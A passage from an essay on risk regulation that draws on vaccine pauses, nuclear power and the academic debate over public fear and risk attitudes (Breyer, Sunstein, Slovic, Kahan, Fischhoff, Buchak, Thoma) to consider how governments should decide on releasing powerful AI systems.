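Critics feared that the pause would frighten people away from vaccination. Polls gave them some support, since people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy had become more likely to consider the vaccine unsafe than safe. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) examined whether behaviour changed too. It compared how much vaccination rose before and after the pause in 19 countries that paused and nine that did not, allowing for differences in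 supply. The share of adults with a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine ended up 0.52 percentage points lower in the countries that paused, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The study does not rule out an effect. Its margin of error is wide enough to allow for a fall of several percentage points. News of the pause also crossed borders, so it could have worried people in all 28 countries and left no difference between those that paused and those that did not. The study excluded Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine.

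American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April after six reports of a rare blood clot in the brain among nearly 7 million doses. Surveys described in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* found mixed reactions that depended on how much people trusted the health authorities. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant was already rising before the pause and levelled off afterwards. People put off by the pause were less inclined to have any Covid-19 vaccine, not only Johnson & Johnson's.

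The clots were a real but very rare side effect, unlike the clusters of symptoms in Japan. Twelve of the 28 European countries later restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine for younger people, who had less to gain from it because Covid-19 was less dangerous to them. The European and American pauses were also short, and each ended with a public decision. The experience in Japan suggests that a suspension does more damage when officials leave it unresolved for years.

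### Telling people about the risks

Officials who learn of a side effect have to decide how openly to discuss it. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* distinguishes several reasons for openness. Some people expect openness to increase vaccination, others want to preserve trust in science, and others think people have a right to the information whatever they do with it.

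These reasons can conflict. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring information about a Covid-19 vaccine, while others read specific information about either its good or its bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to have the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities and reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not increase willingness.

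The experiments measured immediate reactions to short texts, so they can't show whether greater trust would later lead more people to accept vaccines. They are still evidence against hiding a known risk, because vagueness lowered trust without increasing acceptance.

A survey of 763 people hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines provides similar evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that almost 35% said statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61% felt that important information was missing, including information about harms. But people are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and the survey had no comparison group.

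### How societies live with rare injuries

A government that recommends a vaccine for millions of children can expect it to injure a few of them seriously. Most countries with large vaccination programmes have institutions that make this risk easier to accept.

The American system for reporting suspected vaccine side effects accepts reports of any illness after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. These reports cannot prove a link. The 15 reported cases of bowel blockage after RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, were no more than the number expected by chance. But they gave investigators a reason to compare infants who had the blockage with infants who did not, and the comparison confirmed that the vaccine raised the risk.

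Another is no-fault compensation. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the American market. In response, Congress created a fund in 1986 that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. If an injury is on an official list and appears within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. The fund is financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents, so everyone who benefits helps compensate the few who are harmed.

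Compensation for vaccine injuries differs from the payments that Swiss residents refused for hosting nuclear waste, because it goes to people who have been injured rather than to people who agree to take a risk. It makes vaccination fairer, but it is hard to know how much it increases acceptance.

Governments also rely on independent experts to weigh the evidence. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has done this since 1964. It reviews evidence and votes in public, considering people's values, fairness and cost as well as benefits and harms. Its recommendations affect insurance coverage once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts them. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children.

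### A change of control

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, replaced all the committee's members. By September the new panel had advised against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, as Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*.

In January 2026 the US government changed the childhood vaccine schedule to resemble Denmark's. Techdirt, a technology blog harshly critical of Kennedy, complained that he had bypassed the usual scientific review. It also cited a Danish official's objection that Denmark has free universal health care and fewer serious cases of the diseases it does not vaccinate against. American children stood to lose several vaccines because of a judgement suited to Danish conditions. This repeats the mistake made with RotaShield,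 which poorer countries lost because of a judgement suited to American conditions.

Medical organisations sued, and in March a federal court blocked both the new schedule and the new appointments. Appeal judges have since questioned the legal basis of that order (Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). By September, decision-making had stopped (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*). In November the committee still could not meet, which left open questions such as whether to vaccinate babies earlier during a measles outbreak (IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, 2026). Professional societies published their own advice, which one of their leaders called "a Band-Aid".

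Kennedy's supporters can argue that an elected government should control the advice it acts on. Acceptable risk is partly a question of values, and voters cannot remove a committee of experts. But the committee's authority depended on a process that people with different politics could trust. Once a secretary can replace every member at once, each side has reason to ignore the advice whenever the other is in power. Some doctors already ignore it, and one former CDC official now advises colleagues to check changes to the CDC's website against other sources.

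### Applying this to AI

The benefit of an AI system also depends on where people live. A chatbot's medical advice may add little for someone with a good doctor nearby and a great deal for someone with none, so a single global limit could be too strict for the second person. But RotaShield endangered the same children it protected, and each country could have made its own choice, whereas a country that accepts a model capable of helping with cyberattacks also exposes its neighbours. Local benefit is therefore a better basis for limits on harms to users, such as bad medical advice, than for limits on misuse that crosses borders.

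Omission bias makes it easy for regulators to neglect the harm from delaying an AI system. That harm is also harder to estimate than the harm from closing a reactor or withdrawing a vaccine, and companies have an interest in exaggerating the cures a delayed model might have produced.

If regulators order a pause, they can explain what they are checking and when they expect to decide, as European authorities largely did in March 2021. The US government gave no such details when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5.

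Governments could also require developers to report AI incidents, and charge a small levy on AI use to compensate victims of fraud or cyberattacks without making them prove negligence. It would often be hard to establish that AI was involved, since attackers have good reason to hide it. By contrast, investigators were able to link RotaShield to the blockages because the cases clustered in the two weeks after a dose. These arrangements would also do little about the most extreme risks, because a catastrophe might come without any smaller incidents to report, and a fund could not compensate people who had died.

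## Should public concern count when it departs from expert estimates?

Japanese officials suspended the HPV vaccine in response to an unfounded fear, and thousands of people will probably die as a result. The dispute over genetically modified food went wrong in a different way, because trade rules recognised only objections about safety and many people objected for other reasons. A regulator facing public alarm about AI could make either mistake. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over which parts of public concern should count, mostly in relation to nuclear power and pollution.

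### The case for insulating regulators

Stephen Breyer, a US judge who soon joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that the US government spent too much on small dangers and too little on large ones. In his account, the public misjudges a risk, Congress responds with a strict law, and regulators apply it cautiously because the evidence is uncertain. Their caution then seems to confirm that the danger is serious.

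One of Breyer's examples was a polluted site in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. Spending another $9.3 million would have made the soil safe for children to eat in small amounts on 245 days a year instead of 70. The site was a swamp, so no children played there. Breyer wanted a small group of respected civil servants, protected from political pressure, to move money to where it would save more lives.

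The law professor Cass Sunstein reached a similar view, partly by studying the psychology of risk. He reviewed Slovic's work in *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) and expanded the argument into a book in 2005, where he wrote that democratic governments "should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". He wanted independent experts to use cost-benefit analysis to separate the two, and he later ran the White House office that reviews new regulations in this way.

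The method works roughly as follows:

1. Scientists estimate how many deaths a rule would prevent.
2. Economists work out what people will pay, or accept, for a small change in risk. Suppose workers take jobs with an extra 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death for an extra $100 a year. Among 100,000 such workers, employers pay $10 million more and one extra worker dies on average, so economists value preventing one death at $10 million.
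3. Officials compare the two. A rule that prevents ten deaths is worth $100 million, so it passes if it costs $50 million and fails if it costs $200 million.

The public decides how much safety is worth and scientists estimate the probabilities, so a false public belief about how often reactors explode should not affect the result.

In practice the separation is incomplete. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are or may have no better offer, a problem Starr's method shared. A worker who accepts $100 for a risk has not agreed that a factory may impose the same risk on the worker's children. Economists can instead ask people what price they would put on a risk, but some refuse to name one or name an absurd one, and analysts usually discard those answers. This method therefore gives the least influence to people who think a risk should not be for sale.

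### Values that a death count leaves out

Slovic, however, argued in his 1987 article that lay people's idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that technical assessments omit. He accepted that lay people lack some information about hazards, and he did not defend their estimates of how many people die from each cause, since his own team had documented the errors.

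The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette went further in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), arguing that experts' estimates contain value judgements too. When the evidence is uncertain, a scientist can mistakenly clear a dangerous technology or condemn a safe one. Scientists usually take more care to avoid claiming an effect that does not exist, which makes them more likely to clear a dangerous technology. She thought regulators should take more care to avoid that mistake, because a dangerous technology harms members of the public, who usually have less information, less of the benefit and no say.

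Her argument is strongest when a company gets most of the benefit. It is weaker when condemning a safe technology also hurts the public, as it did with RotaShield and the German reactors. But she was right that science alone cannot choose between the two mistakes. Suppose the evidence is consistent with a yearly chance of disaster anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Scientists can report that range, but whether to act on the top, middle or bottom of it depends on how bad each mistake would be.

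### Fears that express a worldview

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticized Sunstein's picture of the public, which they called the "irrational weigher" model. In that model, people try to weigh risks against benefits and do it badly. They proposed a "cultural evaluator" model, in which people judge what an activity means for their idea of a good society and base their beliefs about its dangers on that judgment.

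If they are right, expert cost-benefit analysis corrects factual mistakes but also detaches the law from what ordinary people think society should be like. For example, someone may fear an industry partly because it makes a few people rich and powerful, but a table of expected deaths leaves out wealth and power.

In the same article, Kahan and his co-authors offered what they called perhaps the best defence of Sunstein's programme. When a government openly takes sides between worldviews, people on the losing side may see the rule as an official insult to their way of life. A dull calculation by economists hides that conflict and may keep the peace. They still preferred democratic procedures that were rational and respectful of different worldviews, though they acknowledged these would be hard to design.

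In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, not an alternative to it. Bounded rationality means that people have limited time, knowledge and attention, so they rely on shortcuts. Most people cannot check the evidence on nuclear waste themselves, so they pick up beliefs from those around them. Sunstein agreed that officials who ignore people's values act undemocratically, but he saw nothing undemocratic in ignoring their factual mistakes.

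Looking back after ten years, in *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, Kahan acknowledged that Sunstein's view had become the orthodox one among researchers who study decisions. He rejected it partly because of an experiment that grew out of the dispute. Participants saw these invented results for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
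| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not, so the results favour leaving the rash alone, although the largest number makes the cream look effective. Fewer than half of the participants interpreted the results correctly, and those who were good with numbers did better.

Other participants saw the same kind of figures about gun control and crime. Being good with numbers now helped people much more when the correct answer suited their politics. If this bias came from too little thought, people who reason well should show less of it. But attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results.

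Kahan's conclusion about democracy does not follow even if he is right about the cause. A belief can be skillfully defended and still be false, and a government that acts on a false belief may hurt people who never held it. Kahan and Slovic (2006) insisted in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public perceptions. But they conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want respect for every culturally grounded belief, however misguided.

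With that concession, the two sides hold fairly similar positions. Both would correct false beliefs and respect values, and they mainly disagree about whether officials can tell false beliefs from values. One test is to ask what people would want if they accepted the facts. Someone who opposes an AI system only because they think it causes thousands of deaths would presumably drop the objection if they learned it causes none. Person D in the earlier example would still object, because their objection is to one company having so much power.

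Someone can accept the facts and still have a bad objection. A person who accepts that a factory's chemical kills people nearby, and still opposes any limit on it, seems not to care about those people. But D's objection is an ordinary political one, and D should be able to argue for it without pretending that it concerns safety.

Nobody can observe what millions of people would think if they believed something they do not. Cost-benefit analysis is one way to guess, and asking a small group to study the evidence is another. The dispute between Sunstein and Kahan matters less for AI than its fame suggests, because worldviews explain only a modest part of how people differ over risk, and Americans who worry about AI belong to both parties in similar numbers.

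### Sorting mistakes from values

Researchers on both sides tend to talk about "public fear" as one thing. It has several parts, and they deserve different treatment:

| Part of public concern | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging how common a harm is | Error of fact | Good records can correct it |
| Reacting to one vivid accident | Often an error, sometimes sound | Depends on how much people already knew |
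| Lack of consent | Value | People can agree on the danger and still object to having it imposed |
| Unfair distribution | Value | A total does not show who gains and who suffers |
| Many deaths at once | Mostly value | A disaster can destroy a community that could survive scattered deaths |
| Lack of control | Part value, part fact | People may want control for its own sake or overrate their own skill |
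| Dread | Disputed | It mixes a feeling with several of the reasons above |

A strong reaction to one vivid accident can be reasonable for a new technology and mistaken for an old one, so these reactions are harder to classify than Breyer's argument suggests. Suppose people think a new kind of AI system causes a serious accident either once in 100 years or once in ten, and they consider the two rates equally likely. Their average estimate is then 5.5% a year. If an accident happens in the first year, the higher rate becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and their estimate should rise to about 9.2%. One more car crash should change almost nobody's estimate, because the record of car crashes is so long.

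The main positions can be compared on three of these parts, one of each kind. Some entries are inferred from the authors' general arguments.

| Position | Misjudged frequency | Lack of consent | Dread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breyer and Sunstein | Ignore it when setting rules | Count it at the price people put on it | Discount it where it reflects a misjudged probability |
| Slovic and Shrader-Frechette | Correct it, and question the experts' figures too | Count it even if nobody can price it | Look for the legitimate concerns behind it |
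| Kahan and colleagues | Correct it in ways that do not threaten people's identities | Count it, but expect groups to disagree about what is voluntary | Treat it as a judgement about what the activity means for society |

Nobody in this debate wants to keep a rule that depends only on a wrong number, and they broadly agree that consent matters.

Dread is the most divisive public concern. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994), the psychologist who led the 1978 survey of 30 hazards, gives a reason for counting it and a reason against. A government might demand greater benefits from a dreaded technology to make up for the loss in people's quality of life. But it might also decide not to hold the technology responsible for how people feel about it, even when they understand the risk correctly. Fischhoff adds that anxiety about a landfill can damage people's health even if it comes from a misunderstanding.

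As a compromise, he also suggests counting only the concern that a technology would cause if people understood its risks properly. This seems right for setting a permanent limit, because otherwise a company's rivals could get its product banned by frightening people. In the meantime the anxiety is still real, and officials have good reason to reduce it with better information.

A regulator who counts dread also has to avoid double-counting. In surveys, the hazards people dread tend to be those they rate as catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. If a limit is already stricter because an AI attack could kill many people who never consented, an added penalty for dread may count those features again. Only the unpleasantness of living with the fear is a separate harm.

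### Fischhoff's test of acceptability

Fischhoff proposed a way to decide which technologies to allow. By his definition, a society can accept a technology's risks when each of its members gains more from the technology than they stand to lose.

Fischhoff's test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a technology makes 900 people better off by $100 each and 100 people worse off by $300 each. It passes a cost-benefit test because the gains total $90,000 and the losses $30,000. The usual justification is that the winners could compensate the losers, but nobody requires them to. Under Fischhoff's test, the technology fails until each loser receives at least $300 worth of benefits. If the winners paid each loser $300, they would still keep $60,000 of their gains.

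The test also differs from a fixed limit on each person's risk, like the American targets for reactors. Fischhoff compares a worker who chooses to live by the factory gate, for cheap housing and an easy commute, with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. The same limit applies to both, but only the worker gets much in return for the risk.

Fischhoff proposed that officials represent people through their values, meaning the trade-offs people would accept if they could neither exploit a veto nor be exploited themselves. This is meant to avoid giving everyone a veto, a problem he recognized in the test. If one refusal could stop an AI release, a single person could demand a fortune for agreeing, and someone who hated all risk could block everything.

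A sample of citizens, working more like a jury than poll respondents, would first set general rules about which trade-offs are acceptable. Scientists would then estimate what a technology does to different people and apply the rules in three stages. They would screen out people whose risk is negligible, check whether everyone else gets enough benefit, and adjust the result for fairness or cheap safety measures that the owner has not adopted.

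The rules would have to satisfy only people with "reasonable" values, a standard Fischhoff based on the reasonable person in law. He considers people unreasonably cautious if they willingly take larger risks to avoid smaller ones, such as risking malnutrition to avoid traces of pesticide, and unreasonably careless if they routinely pass up free ways to protect themselves. He compares losing an absolute right to refuse with the compulsory purchase of land for a road, where the owner cannot refuse to sell but must get a fair price.

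This removes the literal veto, but some people will have to accept a risk on terms they reject because others have decided that their caution is unreasonable. The proposal also limits which values count, since an agency would decide which kinds of concern the law allows citizens to consider. Fischhoff admits that no analysis can replace an acceptable political process.

The scheme would be very hard to apply to frontier AI. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of death by one in a million for two billion people who never use it. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, each of them would need about $10 a year in benefits, or $20 billion a year in total. Some would get that much indirectly, for instance from cheaper medicines, but others would not, and no institution exists to pay them across borders. Basing compensation on local wages would also make it cheaper to endanger poor people.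 Fischhoff suggests that an agency might require extra compensation in poor communities for this reason.

The scheme also needs a reliable estimate for each group. Fischhoff would have regulators decide in advance how sure they must be, such as 95% confident that the benefits outweigh the risks. Nobody can justify that level of confidence about the most extreme dangers of AI. The test could then block almost every powerful system or almost none, depending on where regulators put the burden of proof.

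### Have AI specialists earned deference?

Sunstein's distinction between values and blunders works well when someone knows the facts. But specialists' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to 99%, so a layperson who says 5% contradicts no established finding.

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that highly respected analysts in the 1980s disagreed so fundamentally about the cold war that the psychologist Philip Tetlock wondered what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock later collected tens of thousands of forecasts from such analysts and found that, on average, the forecasts did worse than simple statistical rules.

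AI specialists now have a forecasting record of their own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Some of the results were:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
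| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on employment and the size of the economy by now (most forecasters) | No | No |

AI experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. The general public did worse, and so did superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

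People who had warned of very rapid progress also did fairly well. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over its own development within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had expected. They later raised that estimate to 75%.

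Given this record, developers deserve some deference about what their next models will be able to do. Academic specialists deserve less, and the record gives no reason to think the public forecasts better than either. Todd chose the comparisons and had argued in 2025 that progress would be fast, but the misses are too large to be explained by that. He himself forecast that AI systems would score 32% on one difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

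But the forecasts were about abilities and revenue, and abilities are only part of what determines a risk. The last row of the table shows that AI improved much faster than forecasters expected, but its large economic effects did not arrive early. In the German survey described earlier, the public likewise expected less from AI overall than specialists did, but thought it more likely to escape human control. Even if the public expected too little from AI overall, it could still be right about the risk of losing control.

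Specialists usually earn trust by making predictions and finding out quickly whether they were right. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because building a track record would require catastrophes to happen. Specialists can still build a record on smaller matters, such as how often attackers get past a safeguard within a month of its release. Accurate forecasts on these would be some evidence of good judgement about larger dangers, though not proof.

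AI may soon help estimate the risks of deployment. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers still need to learn how well these systems answer conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. A release decision depends on such a question, namely how much releasing the model would raise the chance of an attack. Developers who used their own models to answer it would also have to show that the answers were not biased in their favour.

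Developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their products will do, which attracts investors, and to play down harms, which might delay a sale. Their forecasts of AI abilities still turned out to be nearly right, but they had unusual advantages because they could see unreleased models and partly controlled when new ones appeared. Neither advantage helps them much in predicting what criminals plan to do.

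A developer who estimates a high probability of catastrophe seems to be speaking against their own financial interest, so the warning deserves more attention than a reassurance would. Critics reply that calling a product dangerous also advertises its power. That may be true of vague warnings, but it doesn't explain well why employees resign over safety and lose their pay.

Regulators can defer to developers about a model's abilities, as long as outsiders can test those abilities. They should give much less weight to a developer's estimate of the harm, and its view of how much harm is acceptable has no special authority. The public's estimates of harm deserve no special weight either, and a large majority's belief that AI will cause a disaster is not good evidence that it will. But if a large majority refuse to bear a given risk, that is good evidence of what they are willing to bear.

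### Depending less on the estimates

If nobody can forecast the harm well, a government can look for precautions that work across many forecasts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take roughly this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, since these also changed the world without acting as independent superintelligent beings.

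Their policy is a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI systems with human intentions is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records is safer whether the chance of an AI-assisted attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and the copies also help after a flood or burglary. People who disagree about AI can therefore still agree on keeping copies, while agreeing on a ban on new models is harder.

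The estimates still matter for deciding how much to spend, and resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and colleagues rely on institutions for stability, though they think those institutions need serious reform. Some institutions can also weaken quickly, as the American vaccine committee did in 2025. Recovery is impossible after a disaster that kills everyone, so someone who takes extinction seriously will want limits on the AI systems themselves.

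Fischhoff's question of who gets the benefit also applies to resilience. If a hospital must pay for stronger defences because a company has released a more capable model, patients who never used the model are paying for its risk. A levy on developers could cover the hospital's bill, which is already known, so nobody would have to agree on the chance of an attack.

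## Whose attitude to risk may be used when the gamble is taken for other people?

Developers, specialists and the public could agree on how likely each result of an AI release was, and how good or bad it would be, and still disagree about whether to release the system because their attitudes to risk differ. People who gamble with their own lives can follow their own attitude to risk, but a company that releases a powerful AI system gambles on behalf of millions of people, some of whom would have chosen differently.

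### Two ways to value a gamble

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice. It gives each outcome a number, called its utility, for how good or bad the outcome is. It then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. For a gamble with two outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the best one, this is the same as:

expected utility = worst value + *p* × (best value − worst value)

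Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that rational people may value gambles differently. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, replaces *p* with a function of *p*:

risk-weighted utility = worst value + *r*(*p*) × (best value − worst value)

The gambler is sure to get at least the worst value. Any improvement on that has probability *p*, and the gambler's risk function *r* sets how much it counts. An impossible improvement must count for nothing and a certain one in full. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with an even chance counts for only a quarter of its value, so the gambler is cautious.

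Suppose that not deploying an AI system is worth 0. Deploying it has a 99% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 1% chance of a disaster worth −500.

| Rule | Value of deploying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −500 + 0.99 × 510 = +4.9 | Deploy |
| Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | −500 + 0.9801 × 510 = about −0.15 | Do not deploy |

The cautious rule reverses the decision only because the gamble is close to the limit of acceptable risk. Squaring 0.99 gives about 0.98, so the cautious person in effect treats a 1% chance of disaster as a 2% chance. With these payoffs, someone who follows expected utility would deploy if the chance of disaster were below about 1.96%, while the cautious person would deploy only if it were below about 0.99%.

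A factor of two is small compared with the disagreements over how likely an AI catastrophe is. It is also too small to explain the earlier example, in which A tolerated a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and C tolerated only 1 in 1,000,000. If A followed expected utility and C differed only in risk attitude, C would need a risk function of about *p* to the power of 1,000. C would then value a 99% chance of a prize at less than a ten-thousandth of the prize. Risk functions of other shapes are possible, but C more likely thinks the disaster would be worse than A does, or objects to imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it.

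Buchak distinguishes rational attitudes to risk from reasonable ones. A person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, and so rational in Buchak's sense, but still give far too much weight to the worst case. Buchak admits that nobody can draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution. That becomes a practical problem if the line determines which risks a company may impose.

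### Choosing for someone else

Philosophers have proposed several rules for gambling on another person's behalf:

| Whose attitude to use | Main argument for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Each affected person's own | It respects their choices | One decision cannot follow millions of attitudes |
| The decision-maker's | They have to answer for the result | The people in danger did not choose it |
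| The median or average person's | It counts everyone equally | A large minority may face a gamble they would refuse |
| The most cautious reasonable person's | Nobody could reasonably call it too risky | Caution can also harm people |

Following a person's own attitude to risk seems right when a doctor treats one patient whose wishes are clear. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey of philosophical work on the problem, points out that even this case depends on what a risk attitude is. If the patient values safety for its own sake, a doctor who gambles deprives them of that safety even if the gamble succeeds. If the attitude is only a habitual way of pursuing other goals, like always picking the left of two identical lettuces, overriding it might do the patient no wrong, and a cautious person might even prefer a bolder doctor.

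The rule has a deeper problem when a decision affects several people. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, imagine two policies for Ann and Bob. Under the first, Ann certainly gets a small benefit and Bob has a 1% chance of a large one. Under the second, Ann has a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, while Bob has a 2% chance of the small benefit. With a risk attitude that Buchak's theory allows, Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. But if Bob gets the small benefit exactly when Ann doesn't, the policies differ only in who gets which benefit. Both give a 99% chance that one person gets the small benefit and the other gets nothing, and a 1% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other gets the large one. A government that followed Ann's and Bob's attitudes could therefore make a third person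 worse off for the sake of a change that an impartial observer would not consider an improvement.

Using the decision-maker's attitude avoids this problem. The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that decision-makers should have some freedom to be more cautious than the people they choose for, because they feel responsible if things go badly. But if they can choose which attitude to use, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also be allowed to be bolder. AI developers may well be bolder than average. In the survey described earlier, American students who had just finished an AI course were less averse to risk than the public.

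Using a median or average attitude at least gives the public some influence, but Buchak objects that majorities should not settle questions of risk as they might settle questions of taste. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, it makes sense to buy chocolate for an acquaintance whose taste is unknown. But the fact that most people would accept a dangerous gamble doesn't justify imposing it on the acquaintance when many others would refuse it. She also notes that a typical attitude would give extra weight to the very best outcomes as well as the very worst. A median rule might therefore favour AI projects that, like lottery tickets, offer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

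Buchak's rule is to follow a person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Suppose an acquaintance has moderate shoulder pain, equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. Someone might reasonably choose heat for their own shoulder, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance, because a person left in intense pain is owed a better justification than a person who merely missed out on relief.

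Buchak extends this reasoning to whole societies by asking which arrangements people would choose if they did not know what position they would occupy. If they chose cautiously, they would give more weight, but not all of it, to the people who end up worse off. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* objects that her method can recommend policies that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals. In a talk in July 2026, Buchak (2026) presented a single framework for both known and unknown attitudes to risk.

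Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, accepts part of Buchak's rule. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. They agree on the probabilities and on the value of reaching the summit, but three would turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that cautious people should get more weight than their numbers alone would give them. But he thinks Buchak's rule is too strict, because it would forbid a gamble even if there were only a one in a million chance that the person affected would refuse it. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would not accept the danger.

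The German reactor closures raise another objection to extreme caution. In Buchak's example, the acquaintance gets both the benefits and the drawbacks of the ice. But when Germany closed its reactors, some people breathed extra coal smoke because other people were cautious. Caution can also deny vulnerable people their only chance of a decent life, a point *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* credits to Hecht.

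Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer a simpler explanation of the climbing case, that the leader has a duty not to expose the others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, although a cautious person might prefer the cash. They claim only that such a duty fits people's intuitions better, not that it exists.

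Their explanation is persuasive, and it suggests different rules for different AI risks. Users can follow their own attitudes when a risk falls only on them. When a release endangers people who never agreed to it, Pettigrew's compromise, which gives cautious people extra weight but no veto, seems best. Either way, whoever decides should count the people harmed by withholding a system as carefully as those harmed by releasing it.

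### When a designer sees all the gambles together

An AI system that drives a car or dispatches rescue teams decides on people's behalf. It could decide each case as its user would, or decide all the cases together as a designer or regulator would. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls the choice between these viewpoints the moral proxy problem.

In one of her examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it is equally likely to save three people or nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, as would someone with the risk function *p*², who values the gamble at only 0.75 lives.

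But a designer might have to set the rule for 100 such choices. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that the designer would be unreasonably cautious to choose the certain rescue every time.

Her second example is a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling beside the road. The car has a 0.3% chance of killing that person if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car if it changes lanes. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in their lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, and there is only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

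These numbers support the designer's viewpoint, but Thoma finds problems with both viewpoints. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so there is a case for letting users choose their own settings, especially if they live with the results. Designers who impose one rule take over decisions that individuals used to make. It also seems unfair to blame users for a gamble they would have refused, or to blame designers for the extra deaths that users' caution causes. Engineers usually program systems to maximise the average achievement of a goal, which makes sense mainly from the designer's viewpoint. Thoma says engineers rarely acknowledge that they are choosing this viewpoint.

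Her argument for the designer's viewpoint requires the gambles to be independent, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Copies of the same AI model share the same flaws, so their gambles may not be independent. Suppose there were a 0.1% chance that one software fault would make all 100,000 lane changes go wrong together, causing 200,000 deaths, and a 99.9% chance of no deaths. The average is still 200 deaths, but looking at all the cases together no longer makes a good result almost certain. A designer who accepted the independent risks could reasonably refuse this one.

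### A gamble for everyone on Earth

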